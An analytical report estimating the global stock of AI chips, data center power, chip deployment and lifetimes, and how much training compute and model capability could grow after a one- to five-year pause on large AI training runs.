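By early December 2026 the survey covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. At 0.91 kW each, that is enough for about 17 million H100e, or 40% of the roughly 43 million sold by the end of September. The other 60% could be waiting for installation or in smaller, older or foreign data centers that the survey doesn't cover. Epoch AI estimates that the surveyed sites contain 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. But it calculates the world total from the sales data, so the percentage can't confirm those data. The survey does establish a minimum, because the power and cooling at these sites exist regardless of whether Nvidia's accounts are accurate.

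Estimates of growth in data center power allow for a power shortfall in 2026 but don't establish one. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, they needed about 18 GW, and doubling would have added another 18 GW in 2026. If chips are installed one quarter after they are sold, those due for installation in 2026 were the 28 million H100e sold from October 2025 to September 2026, which needed about 25 GW. The gap of 7 GW disappears if power grew 2.4-fold, which could easily count as "roughly" doubling.

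Data center construction plans look large enough on paper to power the new chips. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, a March 2026 essay in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter highly critical of the industry, put US data centers in active development at 61 GW of IT power, a third of what companies had announced. Finishing all of that in two years would add about 30 GW a year, close to what a year's chips require. But some of those projects are little more than land, and some will serve ordinary computing. The International Energy Agency also reports, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, that grid connections are slow and that many of the gas plants meant to get around them are still at an early stage.

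National electricity statistics provide only a loose check. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* reports the agency's estimate that all data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Assuming a one-quarter lag, an average of about 10 million H100e were running that year. If they ran at 70% of capacity, they would have used about 90 terawatt-hours, including cooling, which is less than a fifth of the total. The total is therefore consistent with the sales counts, but it would also be consistent with counts twice as high. Another estimate of the total, which includes cryptocurrency mining, is 788 terawatt-hours.

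The effect of a real mismatch between chips and power on a pause would depend on its cause. If Epoch AI has counted too many chips, the stockpile would be smaller than expected. If its survey has missed data centers, the stockpile estimate would stay the same. If the chips exist but have no electricity, they would become usable late. Epoch AI puts the usual time to build a data center at one to two years, though xAI once built one in 122 days. A power shortage could therefore delay the use of much of the compute added during a one-year pause. During a three-year pause, builders would have time to supply the missing power, unless chip deliveries kept outpacing construction.

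### Chips sold but not yet running

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the deployment lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two. The choice of lag was based on a May 2025 statement by the cloud company CoreWeave that installation took about three months. Late that year, CoreWeave said it installed chips "within weeks" of delivery. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale before that delivery, when the chips go to a company that builds servers, so the lag from sale may be longer.

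Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, thinks the delay is far longer. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that cloud companies buy GPUs speculatively and take years to install them, and that over $200 billion worth are sitting in warehouses. His estimate starts from more than $374 billion of assets recorded as "construction in progress", an accounting category for things a company has paid for but not yet put into service.

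That category doesn't separate chips from building materials, so the estimate depends on how much of it is GPUs. Zitron's figures imply that more than half is. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking make up about two thirds of the price of a finished data center, which makes his share look reasonable. But companies generally pay for land, buildings and electrical equipment before they pay for chips, so chips should make up a smaller share of an unfinished project than of a finished one. Some of the chips in this category will also already be in racks in a building that hasn't opened, rather than in a warehouse.

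Even if the $200 billion figure is right, it doesn't support a delay of years. At Epoch AI's cost of $26 billion for the servers and networking in each gigawatt, it would buy about 8.5 million H100e. At the price of a B200, about $15,000 per H100e, it would buy 13.5 million. Companies sold around 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 and 7 million in the second, so the warehouses Zitron describes would hold between one and two quarters of sales. Sales have grown so fast that an ordinary delay now leaves equipment worth a very large sum waiting to be installed.

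The satellite survey is also evidence against a delay of years. If chips typically took two years to install, only those sold by September 2024 would be running in September 2026, a total of less than 7 million H100e. The 99 sites alone have power for about 17 million, slightly more than everything sold by September 2025, so the typical lag is probably less than a year.

Zitron's strongest evidence concerns Microsoft. He and the Guardian obtained data showing that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips in operation, mostly H100s and H200s with some Blackwells, and he calculated that they needed about 2 GW. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of capacity was for AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company has chips in inventory that it can't plug in.

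Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of the 34 million H100e sold by the end of June 2026, Microsoft bought about 4.8 million. Its working chips amounted to 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e if 10% to 40% of them were Blackwells. This rough calculation suggests that between half and three quarters of the computing power Microsoft had bought was running. A two-quarter lag between sale and use would give 60%, which is within that range. Zitron was unsure whether the data included chips set aside for OpenAI. If it didn't, the true share was higher.

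Amazon appears to have some chips in storage. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes Nvidia racks arriving every month for sites that aren't ready for them. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites internal documents that Business Insider obtained. According to these, Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. It was keeping some in intermediate warehouses because the data centers had space for them but not enough power. Amazon replied that keeping hardware near a site until the power is ready is good business practice.

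The documents show that the problem exists at the largest cloud company, but the amounts are small compared with Zitron's total. If Amazon stored every rack for three months, at $3 billion a month, it would have $9 billion of racks in storage. The same article says Amazon has begun taking ownership of racks before they reach a data center, to stop competitors from getting them. Taking ownership earlier can lengthen the time between sale and use even if the chips start running on the same day as before.

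Rental prices don't settle whether chips are sitting unused. In October 2026 a B200 cost about $6 an hour to rent, roughly 40% more than at its low in January. We would expect high rents if chips were stuck in warehouses, but also if every chip were running and customers still wanted more.

A lag of one to two quarters fits this evidence best, and the Microsoft figures fit two better than one. At the end of 2026, that lag would leave between 20% and 38% of the stock not yet running. The share would fall during a long pause if output stopped growing, because each quarter's sales would be a smaller part of the total. After two years of output at the late-2026 rate, a two-quarter lag would leave about 15% of the stock not yet running.

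The stock excludes some finished chips because nobody has bought them. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. They would have added about 3% to the stock, and Nvidia could sell them during a pause if export rules allowed.

### How long the chips last

Chips also leave the stock when they fail or their owners replace them. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens, because most AI chips are new. By the calculations above, nearly 90% of the computing power sold by the end of 2026 comes from chips sold in 2025 or 2026.

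Morgan Stanley's accounting team assumes that GPUs have a useful life of up to six years, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The assumption is used to spread a chip's cost over time, and is weak evidence of when chips break. Owners may replace a working chip early because a new one does more with the same electricity, or keep an old one running because compute is scarce. Scarcity seems to matter more at present. A Goldman Sachs trader, quoted by 龙, wrote in October 2026 that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still earned a good rent. Six years is a reasonable working figure, but it could be wrong by several years in either direction.

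Retiring chips at six years old hardly affects the stock of computing power while sales are growing quickly. With sales rising 2.5-fold a year, companies sell about 240 times as much computing power as they did six years before, so scrapping every six-year-old chip would offset only 0.4% of new sales. Even scrapping chips after three years would offset only about 6%.

Flat output changes this, though slowly at first. If output stayed at 45 million H100e a year from the start of 2027, retirements would total less than 7 million H100e over the first four years, because companies sold less than that between 2022 and 2024. About 14 million H100e from 2025 would then retire in 2031, and 34 million from 2026 would retire in 2032. From 2033 onward, retirements would equal output and the stock would stop growing.

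Random failure would reduce the stock sooner. If chips lasted six years on average but failed at the same rate whatever their age, about a sixth of the stock would fail each year. Under rapid growth, this would make the stock about 15% smaller than the estimate from sales counts, which is within that estimate's margin of error. If output stayed flat, about 9 million H100e would fail in the first year, equal to a fifth of new production, and after five years the stock would be more than a third smaller than if nothing had failed.

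A failure rate that high is unlikely, since more than a quarter of all chips would break within two years, and companies that expect to use them for up to six years would almost certainly notice. Actual losses are probably closer to the pattern of retirement by age, with some random failures added. Ignoring wear should therefore cause only a small error for a pause of up to three years, but estimates for a pause of five years or more with flat output have to subtract these losses.

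## How large the stockpile would be after one, two, three or five years

A two-year pause starting in January 2027 would leave the world with about 2.6 times as much AI computing power as it had at the start, if chip output stayed at its late-2026 level. If output kept growing at its recent rate, the world would have about 5.6 times as much. These figures are calculations rather than published forecasts, based on the stock at the start, the yearly output and its growth, and the length of the pause.

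With chip production unrestricted, the stock would grow just as fast with or without a pause, but without one, training runs would grow too.

### The starting values

The calculations assume a stock of S = 50 million H100e on the day the pause begins and yearly output of F = 40 million H100e at that point. Nobody has published a count for the end of 2026, so both values are extrapolations from the end of 2025.

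Sales totaled 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The sales trend implies another 34 million in 2026, which would bring the stock to 54 million, with output running at 45 million a year in the last quarter of 2026.

However, memory supply may have limited the year's sales to about 30 million, which would make the stock 50 million. If the last quarter's share of the year's sales was still the same, output ended the year at a rate of roughly 40 million a year. The calculations use these lower figures for stock and output because they are consistent with the supply limit.

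Using the higher pair would change the multiples below by less than 5% and the amounts in H100e by roughly a tenth. The multiples change little because they depend only on the ratio of F to S, which is 0.80 for the lower pair and 0.83 for the higher one.

Outside data imply a larger stock, but they are a poor reason to raise S. Liang (2026) writes in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a world total of 44 million H100e, while the sales trend suggests that companies had sold only about 34 million by the end of June. The division is unreliable because some of those sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips that nobody had installed yet.

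### The two formulas

If output stays flat, each year of the pause adds the same amount:

final stock = S + F × T

After a pause of T years, the stockpile would be F × T, where F is the computing power added to it each year. With F at 40 million H100e, a two-year pause would produce a stockpile of 40 × 2 = 80 million H100e. Adding this to the starting stock of 50 million gives a final stock of 130 million, or 2.6 times the starting stock.

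If output grows, the later years add more than the earlier ones:

final stock = S + F × (g<sup>T</sup> − 1) / ln g

Here g is the factor by which output grows in a year. Output runs at F × g after one year, F × g<sup>2</sup> after two, and so on, rising smoothly in between. The second term is the total output during the pause. The natural logarithm of g, ln g, comes from treating growth as continuous instead of as a step every January. For g = 2.5, ln g is about 0.916.

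A two-year pause again makes a convenient example:

1. Output at the end is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times its starting rate.
2. Subtracting 1 gives 5.25, and dividing by 0.916 gives 5.73.
3. Multiplying by 40 million gives a stockpile of 229 million H100e.
4. Adding the original 50 million gives a final stock of 279 million, 5.6 times what it was.

Of those 229 million, 65 million come from the first year and 164 million from the second.

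The table shows the stockpile in millions of H100e for a pause that starts in January 2027. The figures in brackets show the final stock as a multiple of the starting stock. In the middle column, spending on chips stays constant while computing power gets cheaper, so output grows by a factor of 1.3 each year.

| Length of pause | Flat output | Constant spending | Output growing 2.5 times a year |
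|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 (1.8×) | 46 (1.9×) | 65 (2.3×) |
| 2 years | 80 (2.6×) | 105 (3.1×) | 229 (5.6×) |
| 3 years | 120 (3.4×) | 182 (4.6×) | 638 (14×) |
| 5 years | 200 (5.0×) | 414 (9.3×) | 4,219 (85×) |

The stock doubles in 15 months if output stays flat and in about 10 months if output grows. Growth was faster in the two years before the pause, when the stock rose more than sevenfold from about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024.

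The multiples in the growing-output column are slightly low because they are calculated from the average output rate for the last quarter of 2026. On a rising trend, output on the last day of December would be about 12% above that average, and starting from that higher rate would raise the multiples by about a tenth.

Extending a pause from two years to three adds another 40 million H100e if output is flat, but 409 million if output is growing 2.5-fold a year. The larger figure is about eight times all the AI computing power that existed when the pause began.

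### What "current output" means

If factories carry on "at current output" during a pause, that could mean either that they keep making the same amount each year or that they keep expanding as they do now. For AI chips, the two readings give two-year production totals that differ by almost a factor of three, compared with about 3% in an industry growing 3% a year.

Assuming flat output means assuming that spending falls steadily. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, buyers could get the same number of H100e for 23% less money every year. For output to stay flat, factories would have to make fewer chips as designs improved, or designers would have to stop improving them.

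If buyers instead spent the same amount each year, which is probably what many people imagine when they think of the industry levelling off, output would grow about 1.3-fold a year. The stock would grow 3.1-fold over two years, not far above the flat case, and 9.3-fold over five years, nearly twice the flat case. The calculation assumes that chips keep the same share of total spending and that prices don't rise, though memory shortages could easily push prices up for a year or two.

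Whether output stays flat or grows changes the stockpile by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 2.9 after two and 5.3 after three. The one-year difference is about as large as a plausible error in the starting values, since Epoch AI's typical error range for a single type of chip is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For longer pauses, the choice of growth rate matters more than any other uncertainty.

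The projections also depend heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, close to the older 3.3-fold trend, which included the surge of 2023. If output grew that fast during a pause, the stock would multiply by 7.9 in two years and 26 in three, compared with 5.6 and 14 at the later, lower rate. The lower rate is the better one to use, for the reasons given earlier, but a revision of this size is a reason to treat three-year projections with caution.

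The growing case fits an unrestricted pause better for the first year or so, provided that buyers keep ordering. Demand was strong before the pause. The same May analysis found that the amount of text AI models process was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures come from a period when developers were releasing better models every few months, so they are weaker evidence about the second and third years of a pause.

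### Why 2.5-fold growth probably won't last five years

The five-year figure in the table's last column, 85 times the starting stock, is the formula's result, not a forecast. Output growing 2.5-fold each year would be almost 100 times as high after five years, and that growth would need funding.

Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of everything the world produces. If the output of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much of it as the year before, spending has to rise about 1.9-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach $3.7 trillion a year after two years, $7 trillion after three and $26 trillion after five, about a quarter of what the world now produces in a year.

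The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, a little less than this calculation requires. With the same improvement in chips, output would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The companies also have less room to keep raising this spending, because it now takes up most of their operating profits. They could borrow more or find outside investors, as some already do, but those investors would have to nearly double their commitments each year.

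Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to increase investment tenfold and look at the returns than to commit to a thousandfold increase at once, and that each tenfold increase will take longer as projects get bigger. The essay is about projects to build new models, but the same arithmetic applies to chip supply. A tenfold increase over two and a half years is growth by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the next tenfold increase took four years, that factor would fall to 1.8, even if investors were just as willing to pay for it.

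Five years of 2.5-fold growth would need almost two such increases in a row. During a pause, investors would also have to decide on the second one after several years without seeing a more capable model.

Physical supply would be a problem too, since packaging and memory plants would have to expand at close to the same pace. Factories would make about 2.6 billion H100e in the fifth year alone. Even if the power needed per H100e kept falling by 30% a year, as it has at the largest sites, that year's chips would need roughly 470 GW, fifteen times New York State's peak demand.

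Growth this fast might be possible if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Epoch AI makes this point about an even faster rate, the fourfold yearly growth in computing power at leading developers. A training pause would make such an acceleration less likely, though perhaps not by much if the models already in use could do a lot of economically valuable work.

Growth would more plausibly slow down. If, for illustration, output grew 2.5-fold in the first year of the pause, 2-fold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and 1.3-fold in each of the last two, the stock would reach 260 million H100e after two years (5.2 times the starting stock), 506 million after three (10 times) and about 1.3 billion after five (26 times). If chips kept improving at the usual rate, spending would reach about $3.4 trillion a year by the fifth year, around 3% of current world GDP. That would be extraordinary for a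 single industry, but much easier to imagine than a quarter of world GDP.

The two-year result barely changes on this path because the slowdown has had little time to take effect, but the five-year result falls by more than two thirds. Assuming growth of 2.5 times a year is therefore usable for one or two years, but it is high for three years and bad for five.

### Testing the other assumptions

The next table shows the final stock as a multiple of the starting stock when one assumption changes at a time. "Growing" means multiplying by 2.5 each year.

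| Assumption | Flat, 1 year | Flat, 2 years | Flat, 3 years | Flat, 5 years | Growing, 1 year | Growing, 2 years | Growing, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values above | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 14 |
| F is 1.5 times higher | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 20 |
| F is 1.5 times lower | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Chips last six years | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 14 |
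| Chips last three years | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 13 |
| Only running chips count | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 14 |
| Pause starts in January 2028 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15 |

**Errors in output.** A 1.5-fold error in F with no error in S is a harsh test because it is unlikely. Recent sales make up most of the stock, so an error in F would probably affect S too. If F were really 60 million a year, companies would have sold 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026. Since they sold 30 million over the whole year, they would have sold an average of only 5 million in each earlier quarter, scarcely more than at the end of 2025, and sales would then have suddenly tripled. If F were 27 million, output would have had to fall during the year.

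An error affecting all of 2026 is more plausible, since a wrong price or growth rate would distort every quarter. If companies sold 45 million H100e in 2026 instead of 30 million, S would be 65 million and F 60 million. If they sold only 20 million, S would be 40 million and F about 27 million. A two-year pause with flat output would then multiply the stock by 2.8 in the high case and 2.3 in the low one. The size of the stockpile is much less certain than the multiple, and could be anywhere from 53 to 120 million H100e.

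Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years. If they last six, retirements make no noticeable difference to the stockpile until the fifth year of the pause. If they last only three, every chip from before the pause would be gone by the end of 2029, and the stockpile would then stay at three years' output, or 120 million H100e, however long the pause lasted.

If chips lasted three years, the multiple in the flat case could therefore not rise above about 2.5. Chips would probably last longer than that during a pause, because owners would have less reason to replace working chips if output were flat and customers were waiting.

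If chip output stays flat during the pause, the stockpile grows much faster when only chips in use are counted. With a two-quarter lag between sale and use, about 18 million of the 50 million H100e would not yet be running when the pause began, leaving 32 million in use. Two years later, 110 million would be running and 20 million would be waiting for installation. The running stock would have grown 3.4-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for the total.

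The extra growth comes from clearing the backlog. With a one-quarter lag, the effect would be smaller, and the multiple after two years would be 3.0. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the backlog grows in proportion to the stockpile and the multiple stays about the same. The flat case in the main table therefore understates how much more computing power people could switch on, unless a lack of electricity kept the backlog from clearing.

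Delaying the pause until January 2028 hardly changes the multiples if output grows 2.5-fold in 2027, because the stock and yearly output rise by similar factors. But the amounts would be far larger, with a starting stock of about 115 million H100e and yearly output of about 100 million.

A published stock figure is therefore of little use without its date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The world's stock passed that level in the third quarter of 2025 and is now more than three times as large. Output figures go out of date just as quickly. If output stayed flat during a pause, the first year of one beginning in January 2028 would add 100 million H100e, the same amount as two and a half years of one beginning in January 2027.

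## How much of the stock new training runs could use, and what it would buy

The largest training runs use only around 1% of the world's AI computing power. The first runs after a pause could be larger both because the stock would have grown and because a developer could use a bigger share of it.

### Who uses the compute now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes 16 million H100e were running worldwide.

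| Developer | Compute used (thousand H100e) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 4% |

The five add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute then running. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the share is about half. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because Epoch AI has to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. OpenAI's figure is more certain because it is based on the company's disclosed power capacity.

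OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. Only a small part of the research half goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation, and models that the companies never released.

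These figures suggest that a leading model takes a small share of the world's compute. OpenAI had 11% of the world's running compute and used half of that for research. If 10% to 23% of the research half went to final training runs, those runs took roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of the world's running compute, averaged over the year.

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026. That would give the company about 7 million H100e by the start of 2027, or 14% of a stock of 50 million. It could make its largest training run several times bigger without buying more chips by cutting back on experiments or on service to customers.

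### The largest data center

Most large training runs need their chips close together, so the size of the biggest site matters as well as a developer's total. The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100e, or 3% of the stock. In September 2024, the largest had 100,000. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028 if construction goes to plan.

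A developer rarely has a whole site free for one run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data center can run many jobs at once. But developers can also link several sites for one run. This is easiest for reinforcement learning, because chips in different places can work on different attempts at a task.

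### From chips to training compute

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500,000 H100e, 1% of the stock at the start of 2027, for 90 days.

1. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, so 500,000 can perform 9.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>.
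2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 30% of peak, they perform about 3.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.
3. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run totals 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

The 30% figure is an assumption. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for ordinary training, mostly measured against the peak speed of a slower 16-bit format, and lower figures for reinforcement learning. At 15%, the same chips would do half as much computation.

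The largest training run with a published estimate is SpaceXAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take about 110,000 H100e for 90 days on the assumptions above. Developers have probably done larger runs since, but they no longer publish enough to be sure. A discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong puts Anthropic's Mythos at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Another LessWrong discussion, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest model of 2026 at 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

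The long-run trend gives a higher estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Eighteen months of growth at that rate, starting from Grok 4, would bring it to 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> by January 2027. There is little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025, so the trend may have weakened since then without being detected.

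The calculations below assume that the last model before the pause took 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which lies between the forum estimates and the trend. The jumps below would be less than half as large if the true figure were 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and nearly twice as large if it were 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

Training compute has grown faster than the stock, which rose about 2.5-fold in 2026. If the largest runs grew fivefold that year, their share of the stock doubled. Developers would therefore use up some of their room to expand training runs in the years before a pause.

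### A bigger share of a bigger stock

The next table shows the size of the first training run after a two-year pause, as a multiple of the last run before the pause. Both runs last 90 days. The first column of results shows the effect of using a larger share of the stock, with no new chips.

| Share of the stock used | Stock unchanged (50 million H100e) | Flat output (130 million) | Output growing 2.5 times a year (279 million) |
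|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as before the pause | 1× | 2.6× | 5.6× |
| 3% | 3× | 7.8× | 17× |
| 5% | 5× | 13× | 28× |
| 10% | 10× | 26× | 56× |

Raising the share of the stock that new training runs use from 1% to 5% would enlarge those runs more than two years of chip production at a flat rate would. A production cap therefore can't prevent a jump in training compute by itself, because developers could still enlarge their runs with chips made before the pause.

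A company in OpenAI's position, with 14% of the stock, would need about a third of its compute for a training run that used 5% of the stock. That is roughly two thirds of the compute it now uses for research. A run using 10% of the stock would take most of the company's chips away from customers for three months and would need more chips than any planned site will hold. After two years of flat chip production, even the 5% run would use 6.5 million H100e, nearly twice the planned size of Hyperion.

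Cost is another limit. In October 2026 a B200 rented for about $6 an hour, or $2.40 per H100e. At that price the 500,000-chip run would cost about $2.6 billion and the 6.5-million-chip run about $34 billion. The larger run would cost about $20 billion if rents fell 23% a year, in line with the usual improvement in chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of current leading runs at about $500 million and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, so a company could conceivably afford a $20 billion run after two more years of growth, but it would be risking a very large sum on a single model.

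After a two-year pause, 3% to 5% of the stock seems a reasonable upper range for the first training run. That run would be 8 to 13 times as large as the last one before the pause if output stayed flat, and 17 to 28 times as large if output kept growing. The increase would be much smaller if a cautious developer used only 1% of the stock.

### What ten times more compute buys

Developers expect larger runs to produce better models because of patterns called scaling laws. When researchers train a series of models by the same method, each with more compute than the last, the models' errors in predicting unseen text shrink along a smooth curve. Every tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the avoidable error. To use the extra compute efficiently, a developer has to enlarge both the model and its training data. Ten times the compute typically means a model about three times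 as large, trained on about three times as much text.

Fewer errors in predicting text don't translate directly into useful abilities. A more practical measure is the time horizon, developed by the independent evaluator METR. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested how the time horizon depends on training compute. They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share a method and differ mainly in compute. In most cases they inferred the time horizon from other benchmark scores.

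The time horizon rose as roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, so ten times more compute made it about 2.8 times as long. The same exponent fitted both families well. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The next table applies the exponent and the doubling time to some of the jumps above.

| Increase in training compute | Increase in time horizon | Equivalent progress at the 2019–2025 rate |
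|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | 1.5× | 4 months |
| 5.6× | 2.2× | 8 months |
| 10× | 2.8× | 11 months |
| 13× | 3.2× | 12 months |
| 28× | 4.5× | 15 months |

On these figures, if the last model before the pause could handle tasks that take a person two days, one trained with 13 times the compute could handle tasks that take six or seven. That would be a large improvement for one step, but proportionally smaller than the increase in compute.

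The extrapolation is long, because the Llama and Qwen models date from 2024 and took far less compute than the runs considered here. Their gains also seemed to level off slightly at the top end. One possible reason is that Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, instead of using more data for larger models. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the levelling but did not remove it. If returns do diminish, the table overstates the jump.

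The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, leads to a similar estimate. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. Suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year over that period, and that better software had the same effect each year as multiplying compute by another three to ten. Each 14-point gain then came from a combined increase of 15-fold to 50-fold. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, ten times more compute would add 8 to 12 points, or 7 to 10 months of progress at the recent rate.

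A large training run can also produce a disappointing model. OpenAI used much more compute to train GPT-4.5 than its earlier models, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it underwhelming when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The extra compute had improved GPT-4.5's general knowledge of text, but by then other kinds of training were improving coding fastest.

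### Better software

Compute explains only about half of the rise in time horizons. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, the other half came from software progress, meaning better algorithms and training data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. They estimate that software progress cut the compute required by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

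Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* uses a similar figure of 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls 3 conservative and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Estimates vary widely because developers seldom reveal how much compute they used, and because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. GPT-3 and OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute, and the newer model's far better score on a test of general knowledge implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A factor of 3 is a sensible working figure, though the true rate could well be higher.

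Software would probably keep improving during a pause that restricted only large training runs. Researchers could still run experiments below the limit, collect better data, and train small models on the output of large ones. In an early case of such training, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the larger model's training compute.

Software progress might slow, though. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software improves as developers use more compute for experiments, and they cite an estimate that each 1% increase in that compute raises software efficiency by about 0.95%. If experiments took a constant share of the stock, software would improve about 2.5-fold over two years with flat chip output, or 5-fold with growing output, compared with 9-fold if it kept improving threefold each year. The calculation treats compute as the only limit on research, so it leaves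 out any contribution from AI systems that do research themselves.

Another possible brake is that some improvements work much better in large models. Nearly all language models use a design called the Transformer. In one set of experiments, it needed 6 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extended to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the same curves imply an advantage of more than 20,000 times. That last number is unreliable because the extrapolation covers more than six orders of magnitude, but the pattern suggests that researchers limited to small experiments might fail to notice that a method would be very good at full size. Once the limit ended, they might also find that their new methods worked better than tests on permitted models had suggested.

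Software's contribution to the jump at restart depends on how large a training run the pause allows. If developers could still train models as large as the last one before the pause, each new model would use the latest software. Capability would then rise during the pause, and only the gain from extra compute would come at the end. If the limit were far lower, the gain from two years of software progress would come at the end too. A 9-fold software gain and a 13-fold larger run would multiply to a 117-fold gain. Under the 0.45-power rule, that would lengthen the time horizon nearly 9-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for the larger run alone.

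A research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would prevent much of that buildup but leave more improvements for developers to find afterwards. In the model from the forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, software efficiency is the largest overhang at the start of a rapid takeoff and the fastest to run out. That conclusion depends on how quickly researchers could make up for lost time, and there is no good evidence on this.

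### What would slow the first runs

A run 13 times as large as the last one needs about 3.6 times as much training data if the developer keeps the usual balance between data and model size. There may not be that much high-quality text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates that a model of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2028, slightly smaller than the 13-fold run here, would need 4.5 times as much data as would be available. It estimates that the model's extra compute and improved design would together be worth a 30-fold increase over the largest model of 2026 if there were enough data, and about a 20-fold increase with the shortage.

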